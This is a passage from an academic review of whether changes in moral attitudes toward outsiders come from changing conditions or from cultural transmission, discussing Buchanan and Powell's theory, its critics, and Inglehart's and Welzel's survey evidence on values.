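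Changes in local conditions don't easily explain why households with British roots in three countries outside Britain began having fewer children, relative to their neighbours, at the same time. A message seems to be why their behaviour changed, as well as how. The same seems true of the Belgian villages, where French speakers cut their family size about twenty years before their Flemish neighbours.

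A defender of evoked culture could still reply that couples may already have wanted fewer children because more of their children were surviving, and that the trial may have taught them how to limit births or shown them that respectable people did so. In that case the message determined when the change happened, but conditions were the reason couples wanted it. Ruling this out would require finding places where the same message arrived but conditions gave people no reason to welcome it.

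### When the condition reverses

Reversing the conditions that gave rise to a trait looks like the most decisive test, because the trait should fade if it was evoked but persist if it was transmitted. Nettle's example of a transmitted trait is the taboo on eating certain meats, which can last for hundreds of years, even after it has lost whatever use it had in preventing disease. If the taboo were only a response to the risk of disease, it should have faded when the risk did.

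The test is harder to apply to moral attitudes than the table suggests. A war or a depression usually affects at least some of a country's neighbours too. If the neighbours also become harsher, the connected society in the example will follow them down, and the two curves may look alike again. "Stays" is also correct only if people go on teaching the attitude. When ρ is above 0, a transmitted attitude fades once the teaching stops, whatever the conditions.

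Persistence can also mislead in the other direction, because a developmental switch would keep adults inclusivist after danger returns, even without teaching. People who grow up after the reversal provide a clearer test. They should be more exclusivist than their parents if conditions explain moral change, but should mostly resemble their parents and teachers if transmission does. Few surveys run long enough, in countries whose fortunes reversed sharply enough, to make this comparison easy.

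### Traditions that follow conditions

There is a good argument that transmitted attitudes usually depend on conditions, although the example so far has treated them as if they didn't. The argument starts from the fact that copying saves people the effort and danger of finding things out for themselves, but the people they copy may be out of date.

When copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who worked out for themselves what to do. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy each other, and the chain back to anyone who checked what works gets longer. In a population of only copiers, nobody would notice that conditions had changed, and a person who did check would do better than everyone else. In the models that Nettle summarises, natural selection therefore leads to a mixture of copying and checking. The people who check gradually bring the tradition into line with new conditions.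 The harder it is to check, the fewer people do it and the longer the tradition lags behind.

This explains why food taboos mostly concern meat, which can carry dangerous infections, and seldom fruit, where a mistake usually causes a short illness. Finding out in person whether a strange group is friendly can be fatal. If the same reasoning holds for morality, people should largely accept their elders' attitudes to outsiders without testing them, and those attitudes should change long after conditions do.

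A tradition like this would still become more inclusivist after enough safe decades, so a correlation between safety and tolerance is weak evidence of an evoked response. Timing is better evidence, because slow correction of an inherited tradition is a poor explanation if attitudes change within a few years of a change in conditions, even in places that have little contact with each other.

### Testing the model on simulated data

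All the tests that Hyafil and Baumard report use synthetic data. They chose values for ρ, λ, ξ and the other parameters, simulated histories from the equation, and then checked whether their statistical method could recover the values from the histories alone. This is a sensible first step, since the true values are known only for simulated histories.

The main test had 5 regions and 400 time steps, which could represent 2,000 years in five-year steps, with about ten surviving books per region per century. They generated 100 such histories and compared four versions of the model: the full one, one without diffusion (ξ = 0), one without an evoked part (λ = 0), and one without either. The best of their procedures correctly chose the full model in almost every history. They also tested a simpler model, in which a society either has a trait or lacks it, with 6 regions and 1,000 steps. The full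 version again did better than versions without diffusion or without an evoked part.

These results show that the method can work when the equation describes the world correctly, which is a large assumption. The equation assumes that doubling the change in income doubles its effect, but an attitude that flips at a threshold would not respond this way. The model also gives each region a single value of *T*, so it cannot separate the young from the old, though Hyafil and Baumard mention separate generations as a possible extension. Because the histories in the main test contained both effects, the test shows that the method seldom misses a real effect, but it is weaker evidence of how often the method would find an evoked effect in a history that had none.

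The method also became less accurate with fewer time steps, and modern opinion surveys typically cover only a few decades. Before using it on such data, researchers would do well to follow Hyafil and Baumard's advice and simulate histories with the same number of regions and observations, to see whether the method recovers the right answer.

Another simulation had 50 regions, with either a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance that any two were in contact. With dense contact, the estimates of ξ and ρ became much less precise, because each region had many neighbours and their average influence differed little from one region to the next. The estimate of λ was mostly unaffected. If this carries over to real countries, which now see much of the same television and social media, researchers may be able to estimate the effect of conditions but not to separate what people inherited from what they picked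 up abroad.

### Estimates from real societies

Researchers have used data on societies to estimate the separate effects of conditions and cultural history, but the results are contested. Mathew and Perreault analysed 457 practices, such as whether people salted their food, in 172 Native American societies of western North America. They compared how well the local environment and cultural history predicted each practice, measuring cultural history by how closely related the societies' languages were and how near to each other the societies lived. Cultural history had the larger effect for about 70 percent of the practices.

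Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder objected that the analysis added up effects across predictors, and that cultural history had more predictors than the environment. Random errors would then make cultural history look more important even if no predictor had any real influence. They also found that 24 of the 457 statistical models had failed to reach a stable solution. Mathew and Perreault (2016), in *Cultural history, not ecological environment, is the main determinant of human behaviour*, replied that their procedure for choosing models already penalised useless predictors, and that the results did not change when they corrected for the number of predictors or dropped the 29 practices with extreme estimates.

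Towner and colleagues also questioned the value of testing environment against transmission, since social learning is itself a way of adapting to an environment. Mathew and Perreault accepted this and drew a useful conclusion from it. An effect of the environment may come from individuals responding to their surroundings or from traditions that have adapted to them, while an effect that persists over many generations can come only from transmission (leaving genes aside). So the share of variation attributed to the environment is an upper limit on the share that conditions evoke directly. This is reasonable, although societies with common ancestry often have similar surroundings, and no regression separates the two influences perfectly.

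Wormley, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *How much cultural variation around the globe is explained by ecology?*, compared nine features of the environment, including rainfall, infectious disease and population density, with 66 cultural variables, including values and norms. The environment explained a substantial amount of the variation even after they controlled for similarities between societies that are close together or culturally related. In an article for The Conversation, they put the amount at nearly 20 percent.

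Controlling for resemblance between neighbouring societies probably removes some of the evoked effect along with the transmitted one, because neighbours also share a climate and its diseases. But some of the 20 percent may come from traditions that have adapted to their surroundings. Differences between societies at one time can also be a poor guide to change over time. Schooling, for instance, explains the differences in fertility between countries far better than it explains how far fertility fell in each. So the environment could explain much more or much less of recent moral change than it does of the differences between societies today.

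## Buchanan and Powell's account of inclusivist morality

In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), Buchanan and Powell proposed a theory of how safety and danger affect moral attitudes toward outsiders, which they developed in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). Such a theory is needed because an estimate that the environment explains about a fifth of the variation in 66 cultural traits doesn't show how safety or danger would change anyone's view of foreigners. Buchanan and Powell start from the comparison with the water flea, but much of their theory concerns what else has to happen, once danger has gone, before people extend full moral concern to outsiders.

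### The case for a tribal human nature

Buchanan and Powell argue against thinkers they call "evoconservatives", who include the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the philosopher Stephen Asma. Evoconservatives start from a widely accepted account of how morality evolved. Early humans lived in small groups that fought over scarce resources, and groups whose members helped one another and distrusted everyone else tended to win. Human kindness therefore evolved together with hostility to outsiders. Evoconservatives conclude that people can't extend their kindness to all of humanity, or at least not for long.

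Some modern evidence supports the same conclusion. *Butchering Benevolence* (Sauer 2019) cites studies suggesting that people readily feel concern for one identifiable person and noticeably less for two, an effect psychologists call "compassion fade".

Buchanan and Powell find three claims in this literature: that inclusivist morality is only an aspiration, that it exists but can't last, and that it has already spread about as far as it can. Against the first, they cite practices that people already maintain at some sacrifice, and in which a being's moral standing no longer depends on whether it can help or harm the group. Many countries outlaw blood sports and pay to enforce laws against animal cruelty. Governments spend heavily on people with severe disabilities, who can neither threaten the majority nor repay it. Courts in a growing number of countries enforce human rights, which people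 have regardless of the group they belong to.

Buchanan and Powell answer the other two claims less decisively. They argue that nobody has a theory showing that moral practices which go against our evolved tendencies must collapse. This is true but only mildly reassuring, and their own account gives reasons to expect reversals. They also note that people already extend concern to millions of fellow citizens they will never meet. Anyone who thinks concern must stop at the national border, as the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner do, has to explain why it got that far. This is a good argument against a limit at the border, but there could still be one further out.

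### What natural selection leaves unexplained

Buchanan and Powell think the usual evolutionary explanations of inclusivist morality fail. They argue that it can't be a direct adaptation, because early groups that refused to exploit animals would have gone without meat, skins and labour, and groups that respected their enemies' rights would have lost wars to groups that didn't.

Buchanan and Powell also don't think inclusivist morality is a by-product of a trait that selection favoured. Their example of a by-product is the enlarged clitoris of the female spotted hyena, which biologists have explained as a side effect of the high testosterone that makes females aggressive. Such a side effect reliably accompanies its cause, but people had empathy, norms and a preference for consistency for tens of thousands of years, and until recently very few had anything like a full inclusivist morality.

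Another suggestion is that empathy, which evolved for helping people nearby, now misfires when we see pictures of distant suffering. Buchanan and Powell reply that closeness has never guaranteed sympathy. Most victims of the Rwandan genocide died within arm's reach of their killers, who were often their neighbours.

Buchanan and Powell acknowledge a gap in the argument from the long delay. A by-product can go unexpressed until the environment changes, and they ask defenders of the by-product view to identify the change. But they identify one themselves, since they hold that inclusivist morality spread when some societies became unusually rich and safe. A defender of a purely evoked account could say that the capacity was always there and that wealth and safety brought it out. The better argument against such an account is that societies with the same evolved capacities and similar levels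 of comfort still differ in whom they include.

### Peace and danger in the ancestral past

A flexible morality could have been an advantage only if our ancestors met peaceful strangers as well as dangerous ones, and Buchanan and Powell think they did. Hunter-gatherers commonly marry into other groups and make military alliances with them, and research on Pleistocene tools suggests that long-distance trade began before language.

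Buchanan and Powell are equally clear that danger was common. Part of their evidence comes from our two closest living relatives. Chimpanzees raid and kill members of neighbouring groups, while bonobos get on fairly peacefully with theirs. Both species are equally related to us, so this difference alone doesn't show which of them our shared ancestor resembled. But bonobos have smaller teeth, shorter faces and smaller skulls, traits typical of animals bred for tameness. This suggests that bonobos became peaceful after they split from chimpanzees, in a region with plenty of food, and that the ancestor we share with both was more like a chimpanzee. Buchanan and Powell conclude that the ancestral environment was mostly unfavourable to inclusivist morality, with local exceptions.

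In *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, Lewens (2019) finds tensions in how Buchanan and Powell use the idea of an "environment of evolutionary adaptation", the usual term for the conditions in which human psychology took shape. For example, in their book they explain why people turn against outsiders by describing harsh modern conditions as similar to ancestral ones, but their explanation of why people evolved to be flexible requires ancestral conditions to include a good deal of peace.

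Buchanan later gave an argument that answers this problem, though he doesn't present it as a reply to Lewens. He argues that there was no single ancestral environment and that the pressure towards tribalism varied across places and times. This removes the contradiction, but the argument then depends heavily on how common the peaceful places were. In the earlier payoff example, with cues right 90 percent of the time, the flexible type beat both fixed types only if threat was present between about 7 and 86 percent of the time. Evidence of trade and intermarriage shows that peaceful contact happened, but not that it happened often enough to favour the flexible type.

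Buchanan and Powell also think that, even during this peaceful contact, strategic self-interest would have governed attitudes to other groups, without much concern for outsiders for their own sake. Favouring one's own group also seems to vary less with circumstances than hostility to others does. So even if the evolved switch exists, its friendly setting is something like cautious trading, which falls far short of believing that a stranger with nothing to offer has rights.

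### The three hypotheses

Buchanan and Powell add three hypotheses to the claim that exclusivist morality responds to signs of threat:

- Inclusivist morality is a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of the ancestral past.
- Gains in inclusion can erode if those conditions return, or if many people come to believe that they have.
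- Ordinary cognitive biases, together with bad ways of spreading information, can make people believe this falsely, especially if powerful people have an interest in their believing it.

Buchanan and Powell count conditions as harsh when groups compete severely for resources, lack markets and security arrangements through which they could cooperate, and face a high risk from infection and from newcomers who take without contributing. The luxury-good hypothesis is only about widespread and stable inclusivist morality, so it is compatible with a few generous people turning up anywhere.

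As evidence for this hypothesis, they note that the condemnation of slavery and legal protection for animals became common at about the time that productivity began to rise steeply in Britain and western Europe, from the middle of the eighteenth century. The timing is suggestive, but much else changed then, including literacy, printing and government. Buchanan and Powell expect wealth and inclusion to reinforce each other, because people who trust outsiders can trade with them and avoid wars.

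If the erosion hypothesis is right, climate change is an obvious worry. In a 2019 review of the book, the philosophers Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly warn that climate change could threaten people's material security and make conditions look even worse than they are. They are surprised that Buchanan and Powell don't discuss it at greater length.

The hypothesis about false beliefs draws on several lines of psychology. According to the psychologist Lawrence Hirschfeld, very young children sort people into groups and assume that the members of a group share a hidden essence that explains their behaviour. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie describes a related error, in which people see one member of another group do something violent and conclude that the whole group is violent. People don't generalise in this way from good deeds.

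Buchanan and Powell explain the asymmetry by how much harm each kind of mistake did. Trusting a raider could be fatal, while turning away a trader meant only a lost opportunity. In the payoff example, trusting a dangerous group lost 6 and shunning a friendly one lost 4, so being on guard was the better choice if the chance of danger was above 40 percent. If misplaced trust had lost 60 instead, being on guard would have been better whenever the chance was above 1 in 16. A mind adapted to such unequal losses would raise many false alarms, and a politician could set one off with very little evidence.

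Buchanan and Powell give historical examples of leaders doing this. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as bacteria and plague-carrying rats, and the propaganda behind the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. Eugenicists, who wanted to control who had children, saw the threat inside their own societies. They described people with supposedly bad genes as a source of infection and calculated how much wealth these people's descendants would consume. In the 1930s the leaders of Germany, Italy and Japan believed that nations were locked in a struggle for survival and had to seize the resources they needed. By acting on this belief, they wrecked the institutions that kept the peace and made the world more like the one they had imagined.

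These cases combine false reports about conditions with moral teaching, and the explanation from conditions needs to keep the two apart. The claim that Jews spread disease is a false report that could set off an evolved response to disease. But Buchanan and Powell also describe a manual that told German schoolteachers to instil the Golden Rule and make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Children could have learned this moral instruction whether or not they had any evolved response to threat. Since the propaganda and the moral teaching reached the same people, we can't tell from these cases how much each contributed.

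### What safety does not supply

Brownstein and Kelly compare Buchanan and Powell's model to Tooby and Cosmides's idea of evoked culture. The comparison fits the response to threat but not the whole theory, which Buchanan and Powell call "no more an environmental determinist view than it is a genetic determinist view". Good conditions make inclusivist morality possible, but something else has to bring it about. In a later chapter, they describe continued movement towards inclusion as not inevitable "or perhaps even probable".

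Buchanan and Powell's main addition is "open-ended normativity", people's capacity to state the norms they have been following, criticise and change them, and act on the new ones even if this reduces their reproductive success. People can also use it to revise their view of who counts morally. Buchanan developed the idea in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012), a critique of Philip Kitcher's account of how morality arose and progressed. Buchanan and Powell insist that any naturalistic explanation of inclusivist morality must include this capacity. They write that explanations relying mainly on modern conditions adjusting ancient moral feelings "will not suffice".

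A simple formula shows how this differs from a purely evoked account. Let *K*(*C*) be the most inclusivist morality that can be widespread and stable in conditions *C*, and let *R* be the level of inclusion that a society's reasoning, teaching and institutions support. Then

*A* = the smaller of *K*(*C*) and *R*

Suppose that *K* is 0.3 in danger and 0.9 in safety, and that a society starts with *R* at 0.2. When life becomes safe, nothing happens, because *R* is still 0.2. If reformers then raise *R* to 0.8, attitudes rise to 0.8. If danger returns, they fall to 0.3, even though the reformers' arguments are as good as before. (Buchanan and Powell don't use this formula, and it is too strict, since they also expect exclusivist tendencies to weaken somewhat whenever signs of threat are absent.)

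On this account, bad conditions should reduce inclusion fairly reliably, but good conditions might do little to increase it for a long time. A rich, safe and intolerant society therefore wouldn't refute the theory. Buchanan and Powell give the example of the American South, where they think attitudes from an earlier, more lawless way of life have persisted.

This also makes the theory hard to refute. If intolerance grows in a safe country, its defenders can say that people wrongly believed they were in danger. If tolerance fails to grow, they can say that the culture wasn't ready. Sauer points out that the response seems to depend entirely on belief, since people who fail to notice that conditions are harsh may not become exclusivist. Buchanan and Powell answer the general worry about falsifiability by saying that philosophers no longer treat it as the gold standard, and that critics should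 ask whether the model explains most of what we want explained. That seems too relaxed. The theory would be easier to test if researchers measured how threatened people felt before looking at their attitudes to outsiders, instead of inferring the feeling from the attitudes.

### British abolition

Buchanan and Powell illustrate the luxury-good hypothesis with the British campaign against slavery. Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries was richer and safer than ever before, as the hypothesis requires. It also had cheap printing, high literacy, freedom of expression and a government that responded to public opinion. British ships still carried enslaved people across the Atlantic in some of those prosperous years, so prosperity alone didn't end the trade.

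The anti-slavery campaigners had to overcome racism and complacency. They also faced predictions that freed slaves would attack their former masters and that the economy would collapse. Many people believed that Africans weren't rational enough to have natural rights, so the campaigners arranged speaking tours and paid for publications in which freed slaves showed that they were. Anti-slavery societies sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions below deck, and then distributed copies. They also worked to win over the clergy, whom people tended to trust on moral questions, and gave them ready-made sermons.

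These methods fall at different points between evoked and transmitted culture. The drawings showed people facts that aroused a sympathy they already had, much as news of an attack can arouse fear. The speaking tours corrected a factual belief and left the audience to apply a principle it already accepted, that rational beings have natural rights. This is close to what Buchanan and Powell mean by open-ended normativity. In the sermons, preachers relied on their authority to deliver a moral verdict, which is plain transmission.

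Many abolitionists believed that slavery was incompatible with Christianity. Buchanan and Powell don't deny that religion mattered, but they observe that Christians and others had also used it to defend slavery, so something else must explain why it came to help abolitionists. They attribute this change to the combination of favourable circumstances, evolved responses, reasoning and good communication.

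This is a plausible account of how the campaign worked, but the campaign is only one case that fits the luxury-good hypothesis. To learn how much security contributed, we would want to know whether poverty and danger caused similar campaigns to fail elsewhere. We would also want to know how much the campaign changed people's moral views, as distinct from the law.

### Fair offers to strangers

Buchanan and Powell draw experimental support from a 2010 study by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger. The stranger says in advance which offers she would accept. If she has ruled out the actual offer, neither gets anything. They play once, so neither can build a reputation.

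A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. As Buchanan and Powell report the results, people from societies with well-developed markets were much more likely to treat strangers fairly, while people from communities without them had little hesitation about very unequal splits. (Generous offers can also be prudent, if the proposer expects the other player to refuse a mean one.)

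Buchanan and Powell say that the groups don't differ in their innate psychology, and that certain norms have spread by cultural selection in populations with strong institutions for cooperation. They then take the results as evidence for an adaptively plastic trait, one that responds to the environment people grow up in.

That conclusion goes further than the explanation supports. If fairness norms spread because groups that held them did better, or because people copied successful traders, then the differences are transmitted, and children in a market town learn the local norm. The results count against the idea that humans are bound to be unfair to strangers. But a general capacity to learn norms could produce the same results, without any mechanism that detects threats and adjusts morality to match. A better test of the mechanism would be whether the same people made meaner offers to outsiders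 after learning of a danger from another group, when nobody had told them how to behave. The study's title also mentions religion and community size, but Buchanan and Powell's summary deals only with markets.

### Where the safe conditions came from

It is odd that Buchanan and Powell rely on cultural selection here, because they are sceptical of it elsewhere. They accept that people tend to copy common behaviour and prestigious individuals. But they object that copying what is common can't explain how an inclusivist norm became common, and that calling a norm "fitter" doesn't explain its spread unless one can say what made it fitter. They also object that theories of cultural evolution neglect moral reflection.

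Brownstein and Kelly think this dismissal is a mistake. British abolitionism and the human rights movement depended on institutions, technologies and norms that cultural evolution had built up over thousands of generations, though they can look like sudden successes. Theories of cultural evolution can also accommodate reasoning through "guided variation", in which people deliberately improve what they have learned before passing it on. Brownstein and Kelly also find it too intellectual to count a change as moral progress only if it came from explicit reasoning.

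The reply about copying is fair when the question is why a particular norm took hold, but it doesn't answer the point about conditions. As Nettle and Heintz's example of institutions suggested, the safety that evokes generosity may itself come from transmitted ideas. If so, one can sharply separate conditions from culture only over periods short enough to treat the institutions as given.

Brownstein and Kelly also worry that the same markets and states that make it easier to include strangers may weaken families, friendships and neighbourhoods. They cite a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries, by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, which found that strong social relationships are "virtually necessary" for being very happy. People who put special obligations to family and community at the centre of morality may see a widening moral circle as a loss, and explaining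 how it widened doesn't by itself show that they are wrong.

### Whether hostility to outsiders is innate

Clarke argues that Buchanan and Powell assume too readily that hostility to outsiders has an innate basis. They rely on findings that it appears around age three, occurs across cultures, and operates automatically. Clarke replies that three is not especially early, since some behaviours appear within days or weeks of birth and children have had plenty of time to learn by three. Clarke also points out that people cook in every culture, yet nobody thinks cooking is innate. Children could also pick up the idea that groups have hidden essences from the language they learn.

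Clarke draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that adults organise children's surroundings in ways that make moral development reliable without genes having to specify the result. This account gives a different basis for moral flexibility, because if adults changed how they raised children, the children's morality would change too.

Clarke also suggests another origin for morality. Human infants are helpless for an unusually long time, and hunter-gatherer mothers have a baby every two or three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees, so they need help from grandmothers, older siblings and others. Concern for others may have begun with this shared care and spread outwards, with warfare between groups of men playing a smaller part than the usual account suggests. Clarke thinks this would change Buchanan and Powell's conclusions only a little, since care can also be conditional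 and can make people aggressive towards outsiders. It might add good parenting to the list of conditions that matter.

Clarke reports that Buchanan and Powell concede in the book that innateness "has not been established beyond a reasonable doubt", though they find the evidence strongly suggestive. In *Reply to Comments* (2019), they accept some criticisms but maintain that none undermines their core thesis. If that thesis is that humans are not hard-wired for exclusivist morality, they are right, because hostility that children learn is even less of an obstacle to progress than hostility that evolution made conditional. Buchanan and Powell also say that their case against hard-wiring doesn't require the capacity to be an adaptation.

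The objection is much more damaging to the claim that conditions explain moral change. If children learn whom to distrust from the people who raise them, safety matters only insofar as it changes what they learn. Clarke's view also predicts that children who grow up only among their own group will favour it even in complete safety, whereas Buchanan and Powell's view predicts that signs of threat will make children more hostile to outsiders even when people from many groups have cared for them.

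### Whether inclusion is out of reach where people most need it

Sauer argues that Buchanan and Powell have conceded the main point to the evoconservatives, and that for most practical purposes the evoconservatives are right. Inclusion is most urgent in places with violent conflict, poverty and persecuted minorities, but on Buchanan and Powell's own theory, the conditions in those places make inclusivist attitudes hardest to achieve. Dense, prosperous cities may foster liberal attitudes, for example, but people must settle many of their conflicts before they can build such cities.

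This is a serious problem, but the conclusion is too strong. Evoconservatives think human nature sets the same limit everywhere, while Buchanan and Powell think the limit changes with conditions. The people who need inclusion also don't always live under the same conditions as the people whose attitudes must change. Enslaved people lived in terrible conditions, but the campaign to free them succeeded in a comparatively rich and safe country. This answer doesn't help with a civil war, where both sides are in danger.

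Sauer also suggests two ways out. One is to change attitudes that are more malleable than empathy, such as disgust. Sauer thinks that the oppression of women in India, for instance, is due less to men's lack of concern than to burdensome norms and feelings of disgust. Disgust can change: people once found life insurance morally repugnant but no longer do. The other is to design institutions that secure cooperation whatever people feel about one another.

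Buchanan and Powell already give part of this answer. They recommend better farming, public health and peaceful trading arrangements, all of which can improve harsh conditions without anyone first coming to love strangers. They also say institutions lead us to treat strangers well even when we feel little for them. Sauer accepts that the circle isn't vicious as long as something other than inclusivist attitudes can start progress. The remaining disagreement is mainly about emphasis, and about whether a society whose institutions treat outsiders well needs its citizens to believe in doing so.

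### Later changes to the theory

In the summary of *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan adds the idea of "surplus reproductive success". Humans became so good at reshaping their surroundings that they could keep moralities that didn't help them have more descendants. This explains why natural selection hasn't removed inclusivist morality. But weaker selection takes many generations to have an effect, so it can't by itself explain why attitudes changed within a few decades. People can respond that quickly to surplus food, money and safety, a response the theory already included.

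Buchanan again argues that inclusivist morality requires more than a surplus. Mass literacy, greater wealth and a culture in which people give one another reasons had to come together. Consistent reasoning is not enough, because people who start from mistaken views about which traits matter can reason their way to exclusion.

The discussion has since broadened beyond whether inclusion is possible. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer lists proposed mechanisms of moral progress, including scientific discovery, moral reasoning, struggles over prestige, and cultural and institutional evolution.

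Buchanan has also moved some way towards cultural evolution. He now explains ideologies as products of cultural selection that spread because they help groups within a society compete for power and influence. They turn tribal responses, originally aimed at other societies, against fellow citizens. He thinks this process may be driving democracy to extinction. If ideologies do spread this way, exclusivist morality could spread even in a country that was becoming richer and safer, because it helped groups there compete.

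## Security and affluence as causes of moral change

Buchanan and Powell's evidence that inclusivist morality depends on safety and prosperity comes mostly from single cases, such as the British campaign against slavery. Political scientists have more systematic evidence from surveys of the values of hundreds of thousands of people. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart 2008) reviews the longest-running part of this work. Inglehart had argued in 1971 that young people in western Europe had different priorities from their elders because they had grown up taking their survival for granted.

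### The scarcity and socialisation hypotheses

Inglehart's theory combines two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that nearly everyone wants freedom and autonomy, but people give priority to their most pressing needs. They put food and physical safety first when these are scarce, and care more about belonging, self-expression and intellectual satisfaction when they are plentiful. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions they lived in before adulthood, and change relatively little afterwards.

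In the formula *A* = *f*(*M*, *C*), the scarcity hypothesis describes *f*, the rule that turns conditions into attitudes. The socialisation hypothesis specifies that *C* is the conditions of a person's youth. On this view, a person who was sixty in 1970 had values that suited the world of about 1920, so Inglehart's theory describes something close to a developmental switch.

Inglehart adds that what matters is how secure people feel, which depends not only on their income but also on the welfare state and on how secure the people around them feel. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test because nobody measured how secure today's pensioners felt as children. Inglehart relies on income and education as the best available indicators. Education is an awkward indicator because schools are also among the main places where people pass on moral ideas.

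Interviewers measured values by asking people which goals they considered most important. People who chose goals such as fighting rising prices or maintaining order counted as "materialists", while those who chose goals such as protecting free speech or giving citizens more say in government counted as "post-materialists". People who chose some of each fell in between.

### Thirty-five years of cohorts

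The 1970 surveys covered Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older, but post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists among those aged 18 to 25.

A gap like this in a single survey could arise because people become more materialist as they age, in which case society as a whole would stay the same. To test this, Inglehart combined surveys from almost every year between 1970 and 1997 with others from 1999 and 2006, and followed each group of people born in the same period. The groups did not become more materialist as they aged, and most ended slightly more post-materialist than they began. As the older groups died, the share of post-materialists grew. In the early 1970s the six countries had four materialists for every post-materialist, but by 2006 post-materialists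 were slightly more numerous. In the United States, materialists went from three times as numerous as post-materialists to half as numerous.

The answers of every age group also shifted together with the economy, especially with inflation. These period effects faded when conditions improved, so Inglehart treats them as temporary disturbances. They still suggest that people's answers depend partly on current conditions and partly on their childhoods.

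The trend then levelled off. People born between 1956 and 1965 were more post-materialist than those born in the ten years before them, but people born after 1965 were no more so than the group before them, and if anything slightly less. Inglehart argues that this happened because security in western Europe had stopped rising. Most people's real incomes had grown little or not at all, governments had cut welfare, and many young people couldn't find work.

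This is the closest Inglehart's data come to a test of hardship in youth, and the result fits the scarcity hypothesis. But he gave the explanation after seeing the result, and a set of ideas would also stop spreading once it had reached most of the people likely to accept it.

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, while in Sweden post-materialists led by 5 to 1. Inglehart also reports that young and old hold similar values in poor countries whose economies have grown little in the past fifty years. This is good evidence that ageing alone doesn't produce the gap in values between young and old found elsewhere.

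It is much harder to say which part of a post-war childhood mattered, because several things changed at about the same time in the same countries. The children who grew up with enough to eat also had more schooling than their parents and watched television, and the adults around them had recently seen what authoritarian governments could do.

### Change within generations

*Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, which covers a longer period than Inglehart's data, reports significant change in values within each generation. According to its analysis, this was a steady trend that followed Europe's growing prosperity, not just a series of temporary swings. If values were nearly fixed by adulthood, most change would have to come from older people dying and younger generations replacing them.

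Early signs of this appeared in Japan. The political scientist Nobutaka Ike compared surveys from 1953 and 1968 that asked whether people should leave everything to political leaders. Among people born around 1900, agreement fell from 52 to 39 percent as they went from their early fifties to their late sixties. Among people born around 1930, it fell only from 30 to 26 percent. The older group changed more, the opposite of what one would expect if values harden with age, though agreement in the younger group had less room to fall.

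Inglehart's own figures on women's rights also seem to imply that adults changed their minds. In 1990, 34 percent of people in five west European countries agreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. A decade later, 23 percent did. If nobody had changed their mind, and one sixtieth of adults had died and been replaced by new adults each year, about a sixth of adults would have been replaced in ten years. For this to lower agreement by 11 points, agreement would have to be 66 points higher among those who died than among those who came of age, for example 70 percent against 4 percent.

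Such a gap is implausibly large. Inglehart uses attitudes to homosexuality to illustrate how much generations differ. On those attitudes, the gap between the oldest and youngest adults in 1981 was 41 points. With a gap that size, generational replacement would explain about 7 of the 11 points. Inglehart accepts that current conditions also matter.

If conditions caused this change among adults, people must remain partly responsive to conditions throughout life. But persuasion could have caused it instead, as with any period effect.

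### What the questions measure

Critics have also doubted whether Inglehart's questions measure values at all. The share of materialists in Japan fell from 38 percent in 1976 to 14 percent in 1980. The political scientist Scott Flanagan argued that basic values don't change that fast, so the questions must be measuring something more superficial. The share of Japanese people who chose "fighting rising prices" was 70 percent in 1972, 78 percent during the oil crisis of 1973 and 57 percent in 1980. Someone who cares deeply about free speech may still call prices the most urgent problem when they are rising quickly.

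Flanagan also argued that the scale mixes concern about money with a preference for authority over liberty. The preference for authority is more interesting for moral change, and people could become less deferential without becoming less concerned about money.

Later work by Inglehart uses a broader scale that runs from "survival" to "self-expression" values. Some of its questions are clearly moral, such as whether people would reject foreigners as neighbours and whether men make better political leaders. Others ask whether people are happy, rate their health as very good, or have signed a petition. Inglehart combines these answers because they tend to go together across countries. But a country's score can rise because its people have become healthier and happier, even if their views on how to treat outsiders have not changed. Answers to the individual moral questions are therefore better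 evidence of moral change than the overall score.

### Welzel's automatic adjustment

The political scientist Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, has turned the scarcity hypothesis into a claim about human evolution. As Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018) summarise the theory in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, people put security first when security and freedom are both scarce, because they need security to survive. As soon as they feel safe, they put freedom first, because it lets them use their talents and enjoy life. On this theory, natural selection has given everyone a mind that keeps its values in line with what is useful in its circumstances.

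Welzel calls the values that follow from safety "emancipative". They favour diversity, creativity, liberty and autonomy over uniformity, discipline, hierarchy and authority. In Welzel's account, the shift towards them is a "self-driven automatism" found in the whole species, so it needs no campaign, programme or democratic government. People adjust to some extent as adults, but most of the change happens between generations, because people hold on to their values more firmly as they age.

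This claim is much stronger than Buchanan and Powell's, since they think safety only makes inclusivist morality possible. If Welzel is right, British abolitionists could at most have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

Beugelsdijk and Welzel examined surveys of 495,011 people born between 1900 and 1999 in 110 countries. They reduced the answers to three scales: collectivism to individualism, duty to joy, and distrust to trust. Younger generations were more individualistic and more oriented towards joy, to the extent that economic development had improved living conditions. There was no clear trend in trust.

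These results fit badly with a purely automatic adjustment of values to conditions. Roughly half of the variation in national values is unique to each country, and it consists of lasting differences in level that Beugelsdijk and Welzel trace to the distant past. If people's values depended only on their conditions, countries with similar conditions would end up with similar values, whatever their histories. The findings fit better with a common response to development from very different starting points, with each country's traditions continuing to influence its values.

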